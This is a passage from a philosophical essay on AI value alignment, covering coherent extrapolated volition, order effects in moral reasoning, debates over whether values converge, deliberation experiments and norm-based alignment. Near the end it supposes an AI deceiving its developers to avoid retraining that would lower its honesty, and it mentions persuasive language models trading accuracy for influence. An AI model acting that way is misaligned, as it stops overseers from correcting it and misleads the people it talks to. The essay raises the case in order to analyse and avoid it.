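You may even find it hard to form the intention to help me. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Gregory Kavka, 1983) illustrates this difficulty. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, whether or not you then drink the toxin. By then you will have no reason to drink it, and since you know this in advance, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. Similarly, if you expect to have no reason to help me once your corn is in, you may be unable to intend it now. I would see this and stay at home. Two farmers who read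 minds perfectly could therefore lose their corn, just as Hume's farmers do.

A promise could solve this problem by giving you a reason that lasts after I have helped you. It would also give me control over whether you may stop, because I could release you. Mind-readers could use promises to create intentions that other people could depend on, though they would no longer use them to tell people about their intentions. This would transform the practice, but its remaining function might matter more than before.

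Even if people had never invented promising, you would probably still have wronged me by letting me spend the day in your field, knowing that I was counting on you, and then leaving my corn to spoil. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that this sort of wrong does not depend on a social practice of promising. It comes from leading people to expect something and then letting them down without good reason. Rawls can still be right that the rules of a practice create the act of promising, because people can wrong one another in this way without promising anything.

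If people could also fix an intention permanently and show others that they had done so, you could lock in your intention to help me in my field tomorrow morning, and I would not have to worry that you would change your mind. You would not need to feel bound by a promise, and you would deserve no credit for resisting the temptation to stay in bed. But if your child were ill in the morning, you would come anyway, even though I would gladly let you off. People would soon learn to add the condition "unless you release me", and would have rebuilt part of promising in a new form.

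An AI that had only recorded that humans value keeping their word could not have worked this out. It would also need to know what promises do for people like Hume's farmers. We can reason about what promises do from inside our own practice, so conclusion 4, that present values give no guidance once their conditions have gone, is too strong. But this reasoning works because the example changes only one or two conditions and leaves the corn, the sick child and the aching back in place.

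### Inventing a way of life

When many conditions change together, people may have to do more than extend their old practices. Dasgupta argues that the ethical facts do not settle how to live with AI, so people must *invent* a way of life. This goes further than claiming that the ideal is unknown, because a more intelligent investigator might be the first to discover an unknown ideal but could not discover one that has yet to be invented.

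Suppose machines could teach every child better than any human teacher. It would still be wrong to neglect or deceive children, and perhaps any plausible ethical theory would imply that. But such theories might not determine whether grandparents should keep teaching children to read. One community could keep the custom for the time the two generations spend together, while another could drop it and find other things for them to do.

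A moral realist can reply that ethics may leave several ways of life open and still rank some above others. That is possible, but a community would still need to settle on one even if several were equally good. An idealised value procedure would face the difficulty of having to predict an invention. As with opera, predicting a way of life does not give anyone the goods that come from living it. An AI could describe some possibilities and let people try them, which would make it more like one of Sand's utopian writers than a judge of what humanity wants.

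People might also be unable to understand the options. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Conitzer, explores this through imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. The ants represent us, and the humans represent a superintelligent AI. Conitzer assumes the ants have managed to direct the humans in some way, and asks whether the result would be any good by the ants' own concepts.

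In one memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, which are tasks that ants can understand. The humans have never studied diseases, so they can do nothing when one comes. In another, the humans have more freedom and want the satisfaction of killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies. Other humans may study anything they like but may take only actions that an ant would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the nest but are forbidden to use an antifungal, and many colonies die. Elsewhere, the design of the ant hill is sacred. The humans fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants on Earth, but the ants never get to live on another planet in a slightly different kind of hill.

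The final memoir describes a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they could comprehend what humans comprehend. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably like to travel close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that the question is meaningful, because ants who understood such an option would have to be different from what they are. He thinks that if the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own ideas about what is good for them more than the ants' own.

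The Council uses a method close to CEV's and has no blueprint of an ideal ant society. It runs into difficulty when it has to work out what the ants would think if they knew much more.

Unlike ants, people can ask questions and learn new concepts. Someone who had never heard of germs could learn what a vaccine does. Conitzer considers the possibility that language, culture and some help from AI would eventually let people understand anything important. He finds this more plausible than the idea that intelligence can't go much beyond ours, but he isn't confident of it. He notes that physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. They can still use and test the theory, so partial understanding can be useful. An AI might explain an unfamiliar option well enough for people to reject it, even if they couldn't fully appreciate it.

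Conitzer thinks much depends on whether moral realism is true. If there are facts about right and wrong, a superintelligent AI might discover them even where human concepts give no guidance. An idealising subjectivist can't appeal to such facts. Where people's present concerns give no direction, she may have to say that the Council has no correct answer to find.

The ants' concerns still give the Council some direction. The ants will never understand what a fungus is, but the Council could be fairly sure that they would want the antifungal, because staying alive was good for them whether or not they understood it. The Council has no comparable reason to send them on a journey at nearly the speed of light.

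## Whether extrapolation from different starting points reaches one answer

Even if Conitzer's ants could understand a journey at nearly the speed of light, one might want to go and another might want to stay in the nest. CEV's designers hope extrapolation would remove many human disagreements, because people who knew more would make fewer of the mistakes that lead them to disagree. But extrapolation could also create disagreements, even between idealised versions of the same person.

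### One person and her possible advisers

Suppose Ana could spend the rest of her life in her home town, in a convent or singing abroad. On a full-information theory, the best life for her is the one she would want if she comprehended all three "both intellectually and imaginatively" (Norlin 1995). Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable because nobody could have that understanding.

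Reports on the three lives wouldn't tell Ana's idealised self how each one feels to someone absorbed in it, so she would have to live them. If she lived them in turn and remembered each, her memories of the earlier lives would change how she experienced the later ones. Sobel's example is an Amish life, which feels very different to someone who knows what the rest of society offers than it does to someone who doesn't. Ana's idealised self could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But then she would remember finding the convent the only life worth living, and also thinking, as a singer, that life in the convent would be a waste. She would still need some way to weigh these judgements against each other.

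Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, says that full-information theories aim for a "birds-eye point of view" on our possible lives. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why both critics think this point of view is incoherent. To decide which way of experiencing an event is best, the adviser would have to occupy mutually exclusive points of view at the same time. A nun may experience prayer as conversation, while an atheist experiences it as talking in an empty room, and nobody can experience it both ways at once.

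This is a serious problem for a theory that promises a complete ranking of lives, but it matters less for rough comparisons. Ana doesn't have to try solitary confinement to know she would prefer a quiet life among friends. An AI that estimates what is good for her can also be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. A subjectivist could also say that where equally well-informed versions of Ana disagree, neither life is better for her. That may be true, but people mostly want advice about these cases.

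Sobel also thinks that the limits that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). Murphy compares this with the complaint that the people in Rawls's original position are too abstract to make real decisions. An adviser who had experienced thousands of lives would judge Ana's life by comparing it with the others, which Ana never has to do. The adviser might regard Ana's life as most of us would regard our own after a severe brain injury, and might even think it not worth living.

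Rosati's other objection is that the advice of a fully informed self may lack authority. If Ana learns that her informed self wants her to enter the convent, she may reply that this person isn't really her. Rosati allows that the advice could have authority if it addressed the concerns that led Ana to seek it. But she worries that becoming fully informed would change people's characters so much that they might acquire traits they rightly find repugnant. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis written in reply, argues that a person's ideals are already among her motivations, so the theory can take account of what kind of person she wants to be. This reply helps when her ideals guide how she changes, but it is less helpful if becoming fully informed replaces those ideals.

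Shemmer imagines an informed self who goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The convert wants the actual person to follow, and the actual person finds this unreasonable. The theory could require the informed self to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Shemmer prefers to limit the advice to what the actual person could in principle reasonably accept. He thinks this gives definite answers but falls short of what we ordinarily mean by a person's good.

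### How the order of arguments can decide the outcome

If the facts permit conversion without requiring it, one informed version of Ana might convert and another might not. The difference could come from something as minor as which argument each heard first.

Suppose Ana gives loyalty to her family a weight of 0.6 and impartial concern for everyone 0.4. Argument A is that a good life needs one ruling commitment, and it leads her to double whichever weight is larger. Argument B is that strangers suffer just as her family do, and it leads her to add 0.3 to the weight of impartial concern. After each argument, she rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

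If Ana hears argument A first, loyalty doubles to 1.2, and rescaling gives 0.75 for loyalty and 0.25 for impartiality. B then raises impartiality to 0.55, and after rescaling loyalty leads by 0.58 to 0.42. If she hears B first, impartiality rises to 0.7 and overtakes loyalty. A then doubles impartiality instead of loyalty, and after rescaling impartiality leads by 0.70 to 0.30. In either order, she hears both arguments and makes no factual mistake.

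More time doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each version of Ana goes through both arguments again and again in her original order:

| Order | Loyalty : impartiality after one round | After two rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 0.58 : 0.42 | 0.56 : 0.44 | 0.54 : 0.46 |
| B then A | 0.30 : 0.70 | 0.13 : 0.87 | 0 : 1 |

While loyalty leads, each round of A then B changes its weight from *l* to 2*l* / (1.3 × (1 + *l*)), and over repeated rounds the weight settles at about 0.54. For the other Ana, each round increases impartiality's lead until loyalty counts for almost nothing. Each Ana could then truthfully report that further reflection no longer changes her mind.

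The order matters here because the effect of A depends on what Ana already cares about most. If A always doubled loyalty and B always doubled impartiality, she would reach the same place either way. Evidence about ordinary facts often works the same way. Two independent clues about which box holds Fred's diamond should leave him equally confident whichever he finds first. An idealiser who filters out bad arguments may not remove the dependence on order, because many respectable arguments also appeal to a person's deepest commitments. The filter also needs a standard for good arguments.

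A designer could also run both versions of Ana and combine the results. Averaging their weights after one round puts impartiality ahead, by 0.56 to 0.44. Letting the two versions vote on which value should come first gives a tie. CEV would probably count this disagreement as spread in Ana's volition, and so be less likely to act on it. This caution is sensible if few of her values depend on the order of arguments, but if most of them do, it leaves CEV little to act on.

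### Do philosophers depend on order less?

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested people for order effects in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). Their participants included more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, about 750 other academics and about 1,400 people outside universities. Each judged a series of imagined cases. In one, a person saves five people by pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley, and in another, a person saves five by switching the trolley to a side track, where it kills one. The experimenters varied which case came first.

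People who read the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two actions alike. The philosophers' judgements shifted about as much as everyone else's. The experimenters then asked about general principles, such as whether it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' answers here too, although many of them must have known both the cases and the principle for years.

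In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some philosophers wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effect of the order in which cases were presented on their judgments. The effect was also no smaller among people who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it.

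These are answers to a questionnaire, and nobody knows whether such shifts would last or add up over a lifetime. A few moments' wait also allows very little reflection. An idealised philosopher would know about order effects and could try to correct for them, but she would need to know what her judgement should have been, and reading the cases in the other order only gives her a second judgement. A realist can say that at most one of the two is true, while an idealising subjectivist has to choose an order, combine the results or admit that there is no answer.

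### The axiom of rational convergence

People covered by the same procedure differ in far more than the order in which they hear arguments. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that much thinking about AI alignment assumes these differences would eventually disappear. They call this assumption the *axiom of rational convergence*, which holds that rational agents would converge on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability and were free from bias and coercion. Leibo and colleagues cite CEV as an example.

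Leibo and colleagues call convergence an "axiom" because they think people can reject it and keep the rest of AI safety, just as geometers can replace Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and still have a consistent geometry. The comparison is limited because a geometer can choose to study flat or curved surfaces, but a theorist can't choose whether two particular people would agree after a thousand years of reflection. Leibo and colleagues themselves say that convergence is something to study empirically.

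Their main evidence is that many disagreements persist when people have more education, information and time. Christians believe in an individual soul, which Buddhists deny. Some communities think fairness means equal shares, while others share according to need, effort or rank. This is good evidence against expecting schools and newspapers to produce agreement, but weaker evidence about what would happen under CEV's conditions, because nobody has ever experienced them. A partisan who uses new facts to defend her side is reasoning in a way that idealisation is supposed to correct.

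Their argument about standards of reasoning is harder to answer, because it applies even under ideal conditions. Some communities are persuaded mainly by repeatable tests, others by sacred texts, the wisdom of elders or agreement reached in discussion. A designer who improves everyone's reasoning has to decide which of these count as good reasoning. She might reply that some standards can be shown to fail on their own terms, since a village that trusts its elders about the weather can notice when they are wrong. It is much less clear what could show the villagers that they were wrong to trust the elders about marriage.

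Leibo and colleagues add that people often can't tell which of their rules matter. A community may punish people as harshly for breaking a useless rule as for breaking one that keeps the peace. People also rely on inherited techniques without knowing why they work, so argument is only one of the ways cultures change. An AI might work out which rules keep the peace. But once people knew a rule was useless, some would drop it and others would keep it because it was theirs.

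They even doubt the distinction between fact and opinion, and they do not assume convergence for any kind of question. Yet they separate disagreements that better information and discussion might resolve from those that come from incompatible values. Drawing this distinction is the more plausible position, and it leaves open how many disagreements are of each kind.

CEV doesn't need the axiom in its full form, because the AI is meant to act only where extrapolated wishes cohere. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips while still disagreeing about pizza toppings. Sarma (2017) points out in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples. An AI with enough resources might therefore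 satisfy people who never come to agree.

Apples are an easy case because each person cares only about her own. A missionary who believes that her neighbours will suffer for ever unless they convert won't be satisfied with a country of her own, and neither will someone who thinks that eating animals is murder. Extra resources help only where people are willing to let others live differently, and extrapolated people would have to agree on that value too. CEV can therefore be cautious without the axiom, but it can do much good only if some of the convergence happens. Leibo and colleagues would still object that CEV gives idealised wishes precedence over the ones people have. Their proposal relies on institutions that manage disagreement.

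### Does more extrapolation make agreement harder?

*CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a forum post, argues that these two parts of the proposal conflict. It considers a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian. Their ideologies predict very little about their daily behaviour, since any of them could be polite, arrogant or kind. Ideology is a better predictor of how they vote or which charities they support, and it best predicts how they would redesign the universe if they could. Almost every one of these ideal worlds would be hell for the other three. CEV is based on how people would answer large questions as "the people we wished we were", so it draws on the ideals over which they differ most.

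The person who proposed CEV replied that its questions needn't be abstract, though he admitted that he hadn't formulated the issue explicitly when he proposed it. The AI wouldn't simply tell the Christian that God doesn't exist and record his angry reaction. It would have people anticipate what it anticipates and react to particular situations they could live through. This reply is partly convincing, because a Marxist who pictured an ordinary day under his ideal system might well reconsider it. But some abstract beliefs change how people see a particular situation, and the Christian may see an otherwise ordinary day on which his daughter stops praying as the worst of his life.

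The post suggests combining people's wishes first and extrapolating afterwards, which in the earlier notation would mean finding a compromise among the starting states *s* before applying *I*. This would make agreement easier, since people already live alongside one another. However, it would build today's mistakes into the compromise. A compromise also isn't a person, so it can't learn something new about how prices work, as the Marxist and the libertarian each can.

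Another commenter expects extrapolated people to cooperate because cooperation has grown over history. A third replies that CEV is an algorithm, not a continuation of historical trends. The third commenter seems right about the definition, but under the clause about growing up farther together, the AI has to predict a shared history, and trends in cooperation would be evidence for that prediction.

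Nate Soares, an alignment researcher in the tradition that produced CEV, is much more optimistic. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he discusses a small group that has to use powerful AI to prevent a catastrophe. He reports that alignment researchers often say that if the group does its job properly, it shouldn't matter who its members are. There should be a "path-independent attractor-well", an outcome that different people would reach by different routes. He guesses that running CEV on him alone would give the same or nearly the same result as running it on humanity, because he cares about fairness and his idealised self would choose to run humanity's CEV.

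This claim is weaker than it first appears, because Soares needs only the people in charge to value handing the decision over, and doesn't need everyone's values to converge. A dictator whose idealised self wanted to keep power would never hand it over. Soares also takes comfort in serious alignment researchers' shared concern for equality and moral humility. But they are a small group who chose the same unusual career, so their agreement is little evidence about humanity as a whole.

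A commenter calls the claim literally false. He argues that almost every person and society could reach many different stable endpoints through reflection, and he agrees with Carlsmith that no way of extrapolating people is neutral. He doesn't find this alarming, and thinks designers should admit that a good method will reflect their own values.

A defender of Soares replies that much disagreement comes from error. He thinks Catholicism wouldn't survive reflection because it is false, so a Catholic's CEV and a utilitarian's need not conflict in the way their present ideals do. He also thinks people would converge on whether slavery is wrong, which he considers more important than whether they like the same ice cream. The slavery example is persuasive, but he assumes what reflection would find about Catholicism, and a Catholic might equally say that the defender's atheism wouldn't survive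 it. Even if much disagreement does come from error, removing the errors might leave several stable outlooks, and someone would still have to choose the method, as the commenter points out.

### Drift, attraction and compromise

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give a fuller analysis in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They ask whether most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They mean a motivation to do what is best, *whatever that turns out to be*. Someone lacks this motivation if she wants to help the poor and would go on wanting exactly that even if she learned that something else was better.

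Today's agreement on values gives skeptics little confidence that extrapolation would reach one answer. People with very different values all want health and wealth, partly because these are useful for almost anything. Once technology can supply all the health and wealth anyone needs, people will turn to what they want for its own sake. A life designed for the greatest pleasure might become an unchanging state of bliss, which someone who values satisfying preferences might regard as barely a life. People also conform under pressure. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

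People have done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as at least partly a random walk through possible views. Two people who start together and each walk ten metres in any direction are still close, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart.

How far apart people end up depends heavily on whether anything pulls them back towards a common point. If two people start at the same point on a line and each takes random steps of typical length 1, their typical distance apart after *n* steps is √(2*n*), which is about 141 after 10,000 steps. If each of them also moves a tenth of the way back towards a common point before each step, this distance levels off at about 3.2. A weak pull can therefore keep people close together despite a lot of random drift, provided that it pulls everyone towards the same point.

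Past moral progress might be evidence of such a pull. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is weak evidence, since people shaped by modern values will naturally regard a trend towards those values as progress. The trend could have come from a few contingent events, from an industrial economy that rewarded liberal societies, or from the pressure of trade and war. None of these causes has to continue after machines take over most work. Past reforms also often depended on the victims speaking up. Chickens can't do this, and designers could make digital minds unwilling to do it.

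The trend toward shared values may be weaker than many people suppose. In *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed surveys of more than 400,000 people in 76 countries. Between 1981 and 2022, values diverged worldwide, most sharply over tolerance and self-expression, while neighbouring countries became more alike. People's own regions seem to have influenced their values most over these four decades. But most of these people were far from ideal conditions, so the study doesn't show where reflection would lead.

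If moral realism is true, the moral truth might lead everyone to the same view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely if realism is true, but that the true view would probably strike most people as strange. People might then accept it without caring about it, or avoid learning it in case it changed what they cared about. If realism is false, people lack that shared reason to converge. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to settle which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people picking the same needle from an astronomically large haystack. People could also differ over how to reflect.

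Yudkowsky hoped for coherence partly because human minds resemble one another. Moorhouse and MacAskill think their argument makes it less plausible that humans would converge with one another while aliens and AIs wouldn't. They argue that shared human preferences aren't specific enough to pick out a precise goal, so anything strong enough to bring humans together would probably affect other minds too. This depends on their premise that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. CEV can have the more modest goal of a decent future that hardly anyone would strongly oppose, and human similarity may be enough for that.

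They are more hopeful about compromise. Suppose most people want a utopia that makes sense to ordinary people today, and a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Two groups could also share the same resources. If one values bliss and the other wisdom, they could agree to create people who have both. MacAskill used to put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent because of the arguments for convergence and compromise.

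Similar groups may find it harder to trade. Two groups who both value worship above everything, but worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Bargaining also allows threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her, and Bob may then think the world is worse than if she had never existed. If only a few people hold power, some views may have no one to bargain for them.

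Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would avoid bluffing, because the AI predicts what people would want instead of relying on what they say. But its coherence rule lets a group with a strong and clear wish block an action without giving anything in return. Under a system of trade, the others could at least offer that group something to change its mind. But trade depends on who owns what at the start, and a child or a chicken has nothing to offer.

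### Evidence from organised deliberation

Researchers have tested whether discussion brings people's opinions closer together. In a *deliberative poll*, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, a representative sample of citizens answers a questionnaire. They then read balanced briefing papers, talk in small moderated groups and question experts before answering the questionnaire again. The poll is meant to show what the public would think under good conditions for thinking, which is similar to the aim of an idealised value procedure.

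In September 2019, more than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Texas discussing immigration, health care and other divisive issues. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin et al., 2021) reports large changes in their views. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to come legally fell from about 79 to 40 per cent. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from about 62 to 21 per cent. The researchers put the same questions to a control group who didn't attend.

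Changes this large don't mean that discussion generally makes people think alike. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin and colleagues examined 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue, from 21 deliberative polls, and found that opinions within groups became only slightly more similar. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List and colleagues found a different kind of agreement. After deliberating, more people ranked the options as if they lay along one shared line, for instance from cheapest to cleanest, although they still had different favourites. When everyone ranks options this way, majority votes can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Even if people never agreed, that would be useful for *V*, which has to combine their wishes.

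The people someone deliberates with can also affect the views they reach. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which 63 Colorado residents discussed climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Residents of Boulder, a mostly liberal city, talked with one another, as did residents of Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Members of each group came to agree more among themselves, but the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, so the two groups ended up further apart. An AI that modelled people growing up in separate communities might predict the same result on a larger scale.

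In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues used AI to mediate group discussions. Members of small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticised the winning draft and the system revised it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, which is only a modest preference. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, though people can endorse the same statement for different reasons.

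If everyone reflected with the help of the same persuasive AI system, they might converge on whatever it argued for, and their agreement wouldn't show that their own values had led them there. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models that tried to persuade them. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

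These experiments lasted hours or days, and most dealt with policies on which people could change their minds without giving up anything central to their lives. A Republican can drop a proposal about immigration and still go to the same church. Within each experiment, participants shared a country and usually a language, a legal system and a rough idea of what a fair discussion is. The organisers added moderators and agreed rules. These institutions could have produced much of the agreement, so we can't infer from the results what would happen between people who don't share them.

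A closer test of CEV would bring together people from communities with different ideas of what makes an argument good, and give them years to learn one another's practices. They would probably develop shared practices along the way. If they then agreed, it would be hard to tell whether the arguments had persuaded them or they had got used to living together. Either kind of agreement would count under CEV, which includes what people would want if they "had grown up farther together".

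## Value-learning proposals that start from practices

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put a stray phone aside for its owner. At the time, researchers expected that a designer would have to write such common sense into the robot's goal. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2024) points out that a language model can already tell which object somebody is likely to want back. The model learned the difference from the writing of people who tidy rooms and lose things, so nobody had to predict what humanity would want done with lost phones after long reflection.

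Several recent proposals extend this kind of learning to values. They draw on what people do, approve of and agree to within existing practices, so they don't depend on everyone eventually converging. But each needs a way to tell good practice from bad, and this usually brings back some form of idealisation.

### Learning what is appropriate

Leibo and colleagues ask how people can live together, rather than what everyone's better self would want. They think societies survive deep disagreement because people share ways of settling conflicts, including a sense of what behaviour is appropriate in each situation. For example, a joke that suits a comedy forum doesn't suit a company's technical support forum, even if the same people read both.

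They define a *sanction* as anything people say or do that conveys social approval or disapproval. Among strangers, a behaviour is a *norm* if people conventionally approve of it or disapprove of the alternative. People can state some norms as laws or proverbs. Nobody can state exactly how close to stand to someone while talking, but people notice when a stranger gets it wrong. An AI could learn both kinds of norm from people's reactions.

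In their 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues propose four design principles. *Contextual grounding* means giving the system information about its situation, such as people's roles, the region and the time of day. Without it, developers must choose defaults acceptable in the strictest setting, so a model that can't tell a casino from a library always behaves as if it were in the library. *Community customization* lets different groups shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society. *Continual adaptation* means the system keeps learning from approval and disapproval after release. *Polycentric governance* divides decisions about the system among overlapping authorities, including users, app developers, platforms and regulators.

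The first principle raises an obvious privacy concern, because a system that adjusts its tone for a recent widow has to know that her husband has died. Leibo and colleagues accept that grounding requires strong privacy protections, such as processing data on the user's own device.

Limits on customisation bring idealisation back in. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the provider of the underlying model should maintain basic safety guardrails while others adapt it. They also rely on widely shared condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, which they regard as a principle people defend for practical reasons, not a timeless truth. Someone still has to decide which condemnations to build into the model. Many communities condemn blasphemy as strongly as violence, so the provider can't tell from people's reactions alone which rules they need in order to live together.

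### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also want AI systems to follow norms, but norms that the people affected have negotiated. The paper criticises the common assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values and that a system is aligned if it satisfies those preferences.

Researchers often infer preferences with a model called Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person chooses option *c* is proportional to

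exp(*β* × E[*U*(*c*)]),

where E[*U*(*c*)] is the expected value of the option to her and *β* measures how reliably she picks the better one. If tea is worth 2 to Ana, coffee is worth 1 and *β* is 1, she chooses tea about 73 per cent of the time. If *β* is 0, she chooses at random. An AI can work backwards from her choices to her values, but the choices depend only on the product of *β* and *U*. If tea were worth −2 to her, coffee −1 and *β* were −1, she would tend to pick the drink she liked less, and her choices would look exactly the same. No amount of watching her drink tea can rule this out, which is Armstrong's objection to inferring preferences from actions alone.

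Tan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and can't always compare those values on one scale. Someone rating two answers from a chatbot may prefer the first overall but think the second is more honest. A system that learns only her overall preference misses her judgement about honesty.

They therefore propose aligning each system with standards that suit its social role. A narrow system would follow criteria for its task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. The people with a stake in each standard would agree on it.

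This fits MacIntyre's view that practices have standards of their own, since people already know a good deal about what makes a good nurse or librarian. But nobody has experience of one assistant that serves hundreds of millions of people, so much of the ideal for it would have to be invented. Negotiation also favours the powerful. If a delivery company negotiates with its drivers over the software that schedules their shifts, drivers who can't afford to lose their jobs may agree to almost anything. The designers could instead ask what the drivers would accept if they were well informed and as powerful as the company. That would be an idealised value procedure again, though a local one whose results the drivers could dispute.

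*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, extends the alignment problem to institutions. An AI that does exactly what a company wants can still cause harm if the company's goals conflict with other people's. The paper proposes aligning AI systems and institutions together, using *thick models of value*, which Laukkonen and colleagues describe as encoding practices, roles and institutional norms.

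Suppose a violinist misses dinner with friends to rehearse. A simple preference model records that she ranked rehearsing above dinner. A thick model could record that she plays in a quartet, that the other three depend on her, and that arriving prepared is part of being a good member. It could then predict that she would go to the dinner if the others cancelled the rehearsal.

Edelman and colleagues also want their models to separate lasting values from passing preferences, and to apply those values in new areas. Both tasks require idealisation. *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, 2024) describes an earlier trial in which 500 ordinary Americans did some of this idealising. Participants discussed with a chatbot how an AI should answer difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot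 helped them state the values behind their answers. They then read short stories in which a person moved from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph" that points towards the values people considered wiser.

About 89 per cent of participants thought the resulting graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Each participant judged only one change at a time, which is much easier than judging a vastly expanded version of oneself. But a series of such changes may lead to values that people would have rejected at the start. The fairness ratings don't show whether this happens, and a different set of stories might have produced a different graph.

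### Promoting kindness kindly

In his essay in The Gradient, Grietzer proposes a rule for how an AI should make decisions. He argues that kindness and honesty resemble practices such as mathematics, except that people can exercise them in any activity. Someone devoted to kindness wants more kindness in the future but tries to bring it about by kind means.

This avoids a problem with treating virtues as quantities to maximise. Suppose an AI wants to maximise its own honesty over its lifetime, and its developers plan to retrain it in a way that would make it slightly less honest. It then has a reason to deceive them now to prevent the retraining. Developers could impose an outright ban on lying, but Grietzer notes that many researchers expect an advanced AI to find ways around such bans.

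His rule gives an act *a* the score

*f*(*x*(*a*)) + *g*(*F*(*a*)).

Here *x*(*a*) is how kind the act is, and *F*(*a*) is the total kindness the agent expects from its own later acts if it does *a*. The functions *f* and *g* both have upper limits, and the limit on *g* is lower. Grietzer gives no numbers, so suppose the limits are 10 and 3. A care robot is looking after a frightened patient and has three options:

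| Act | Kindness now (at most 10) | Expected later kindness (at most 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sit with the patient all evening | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Leave him crying and study how to be a better carer | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sit with him and learn from him what helps | 8 | 3 | 11 |

The robot ranks learning from the patient first, staying with him second and leaving last. It gives up one point of present kindness to become a better carer, but it won't abandon him for the same benefit. Under this rule, later kindness can add at most three points. Without that limit, if studying tonight would let the robot help thousands of future patients, a very large later score could outweigh his distress.

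Grietzer weights the present so heavily because we know fairly well what it is to treat someone kindly today, but much less about what a vast quantity of future kindness would consist of. A system willing to be cruel for the sake of that quantity would probably be aiming at something we wouldn't call kindness. He also suggests a fuller version of the rule with a third score, for the later kindness of everyone else.

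The limit applies to each decision separately, so small sacrifices can add up. Every evening, the robot would choose an act scoring 7.5 and 3 over one scoring 9 and 1. Each time it would be a little less kind than it could have been, and the rule sets no limit on the total sacrifice.

The rule also works only if there are almost always acts like the robot's third option, which are very kind and also strongly promote later kindness. This assumption about the world is similar to Grietzer's claim that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics. If such acts are available, the robot loses little by refusing cruel shortcuts, and its trainers will have good results to reinforce.

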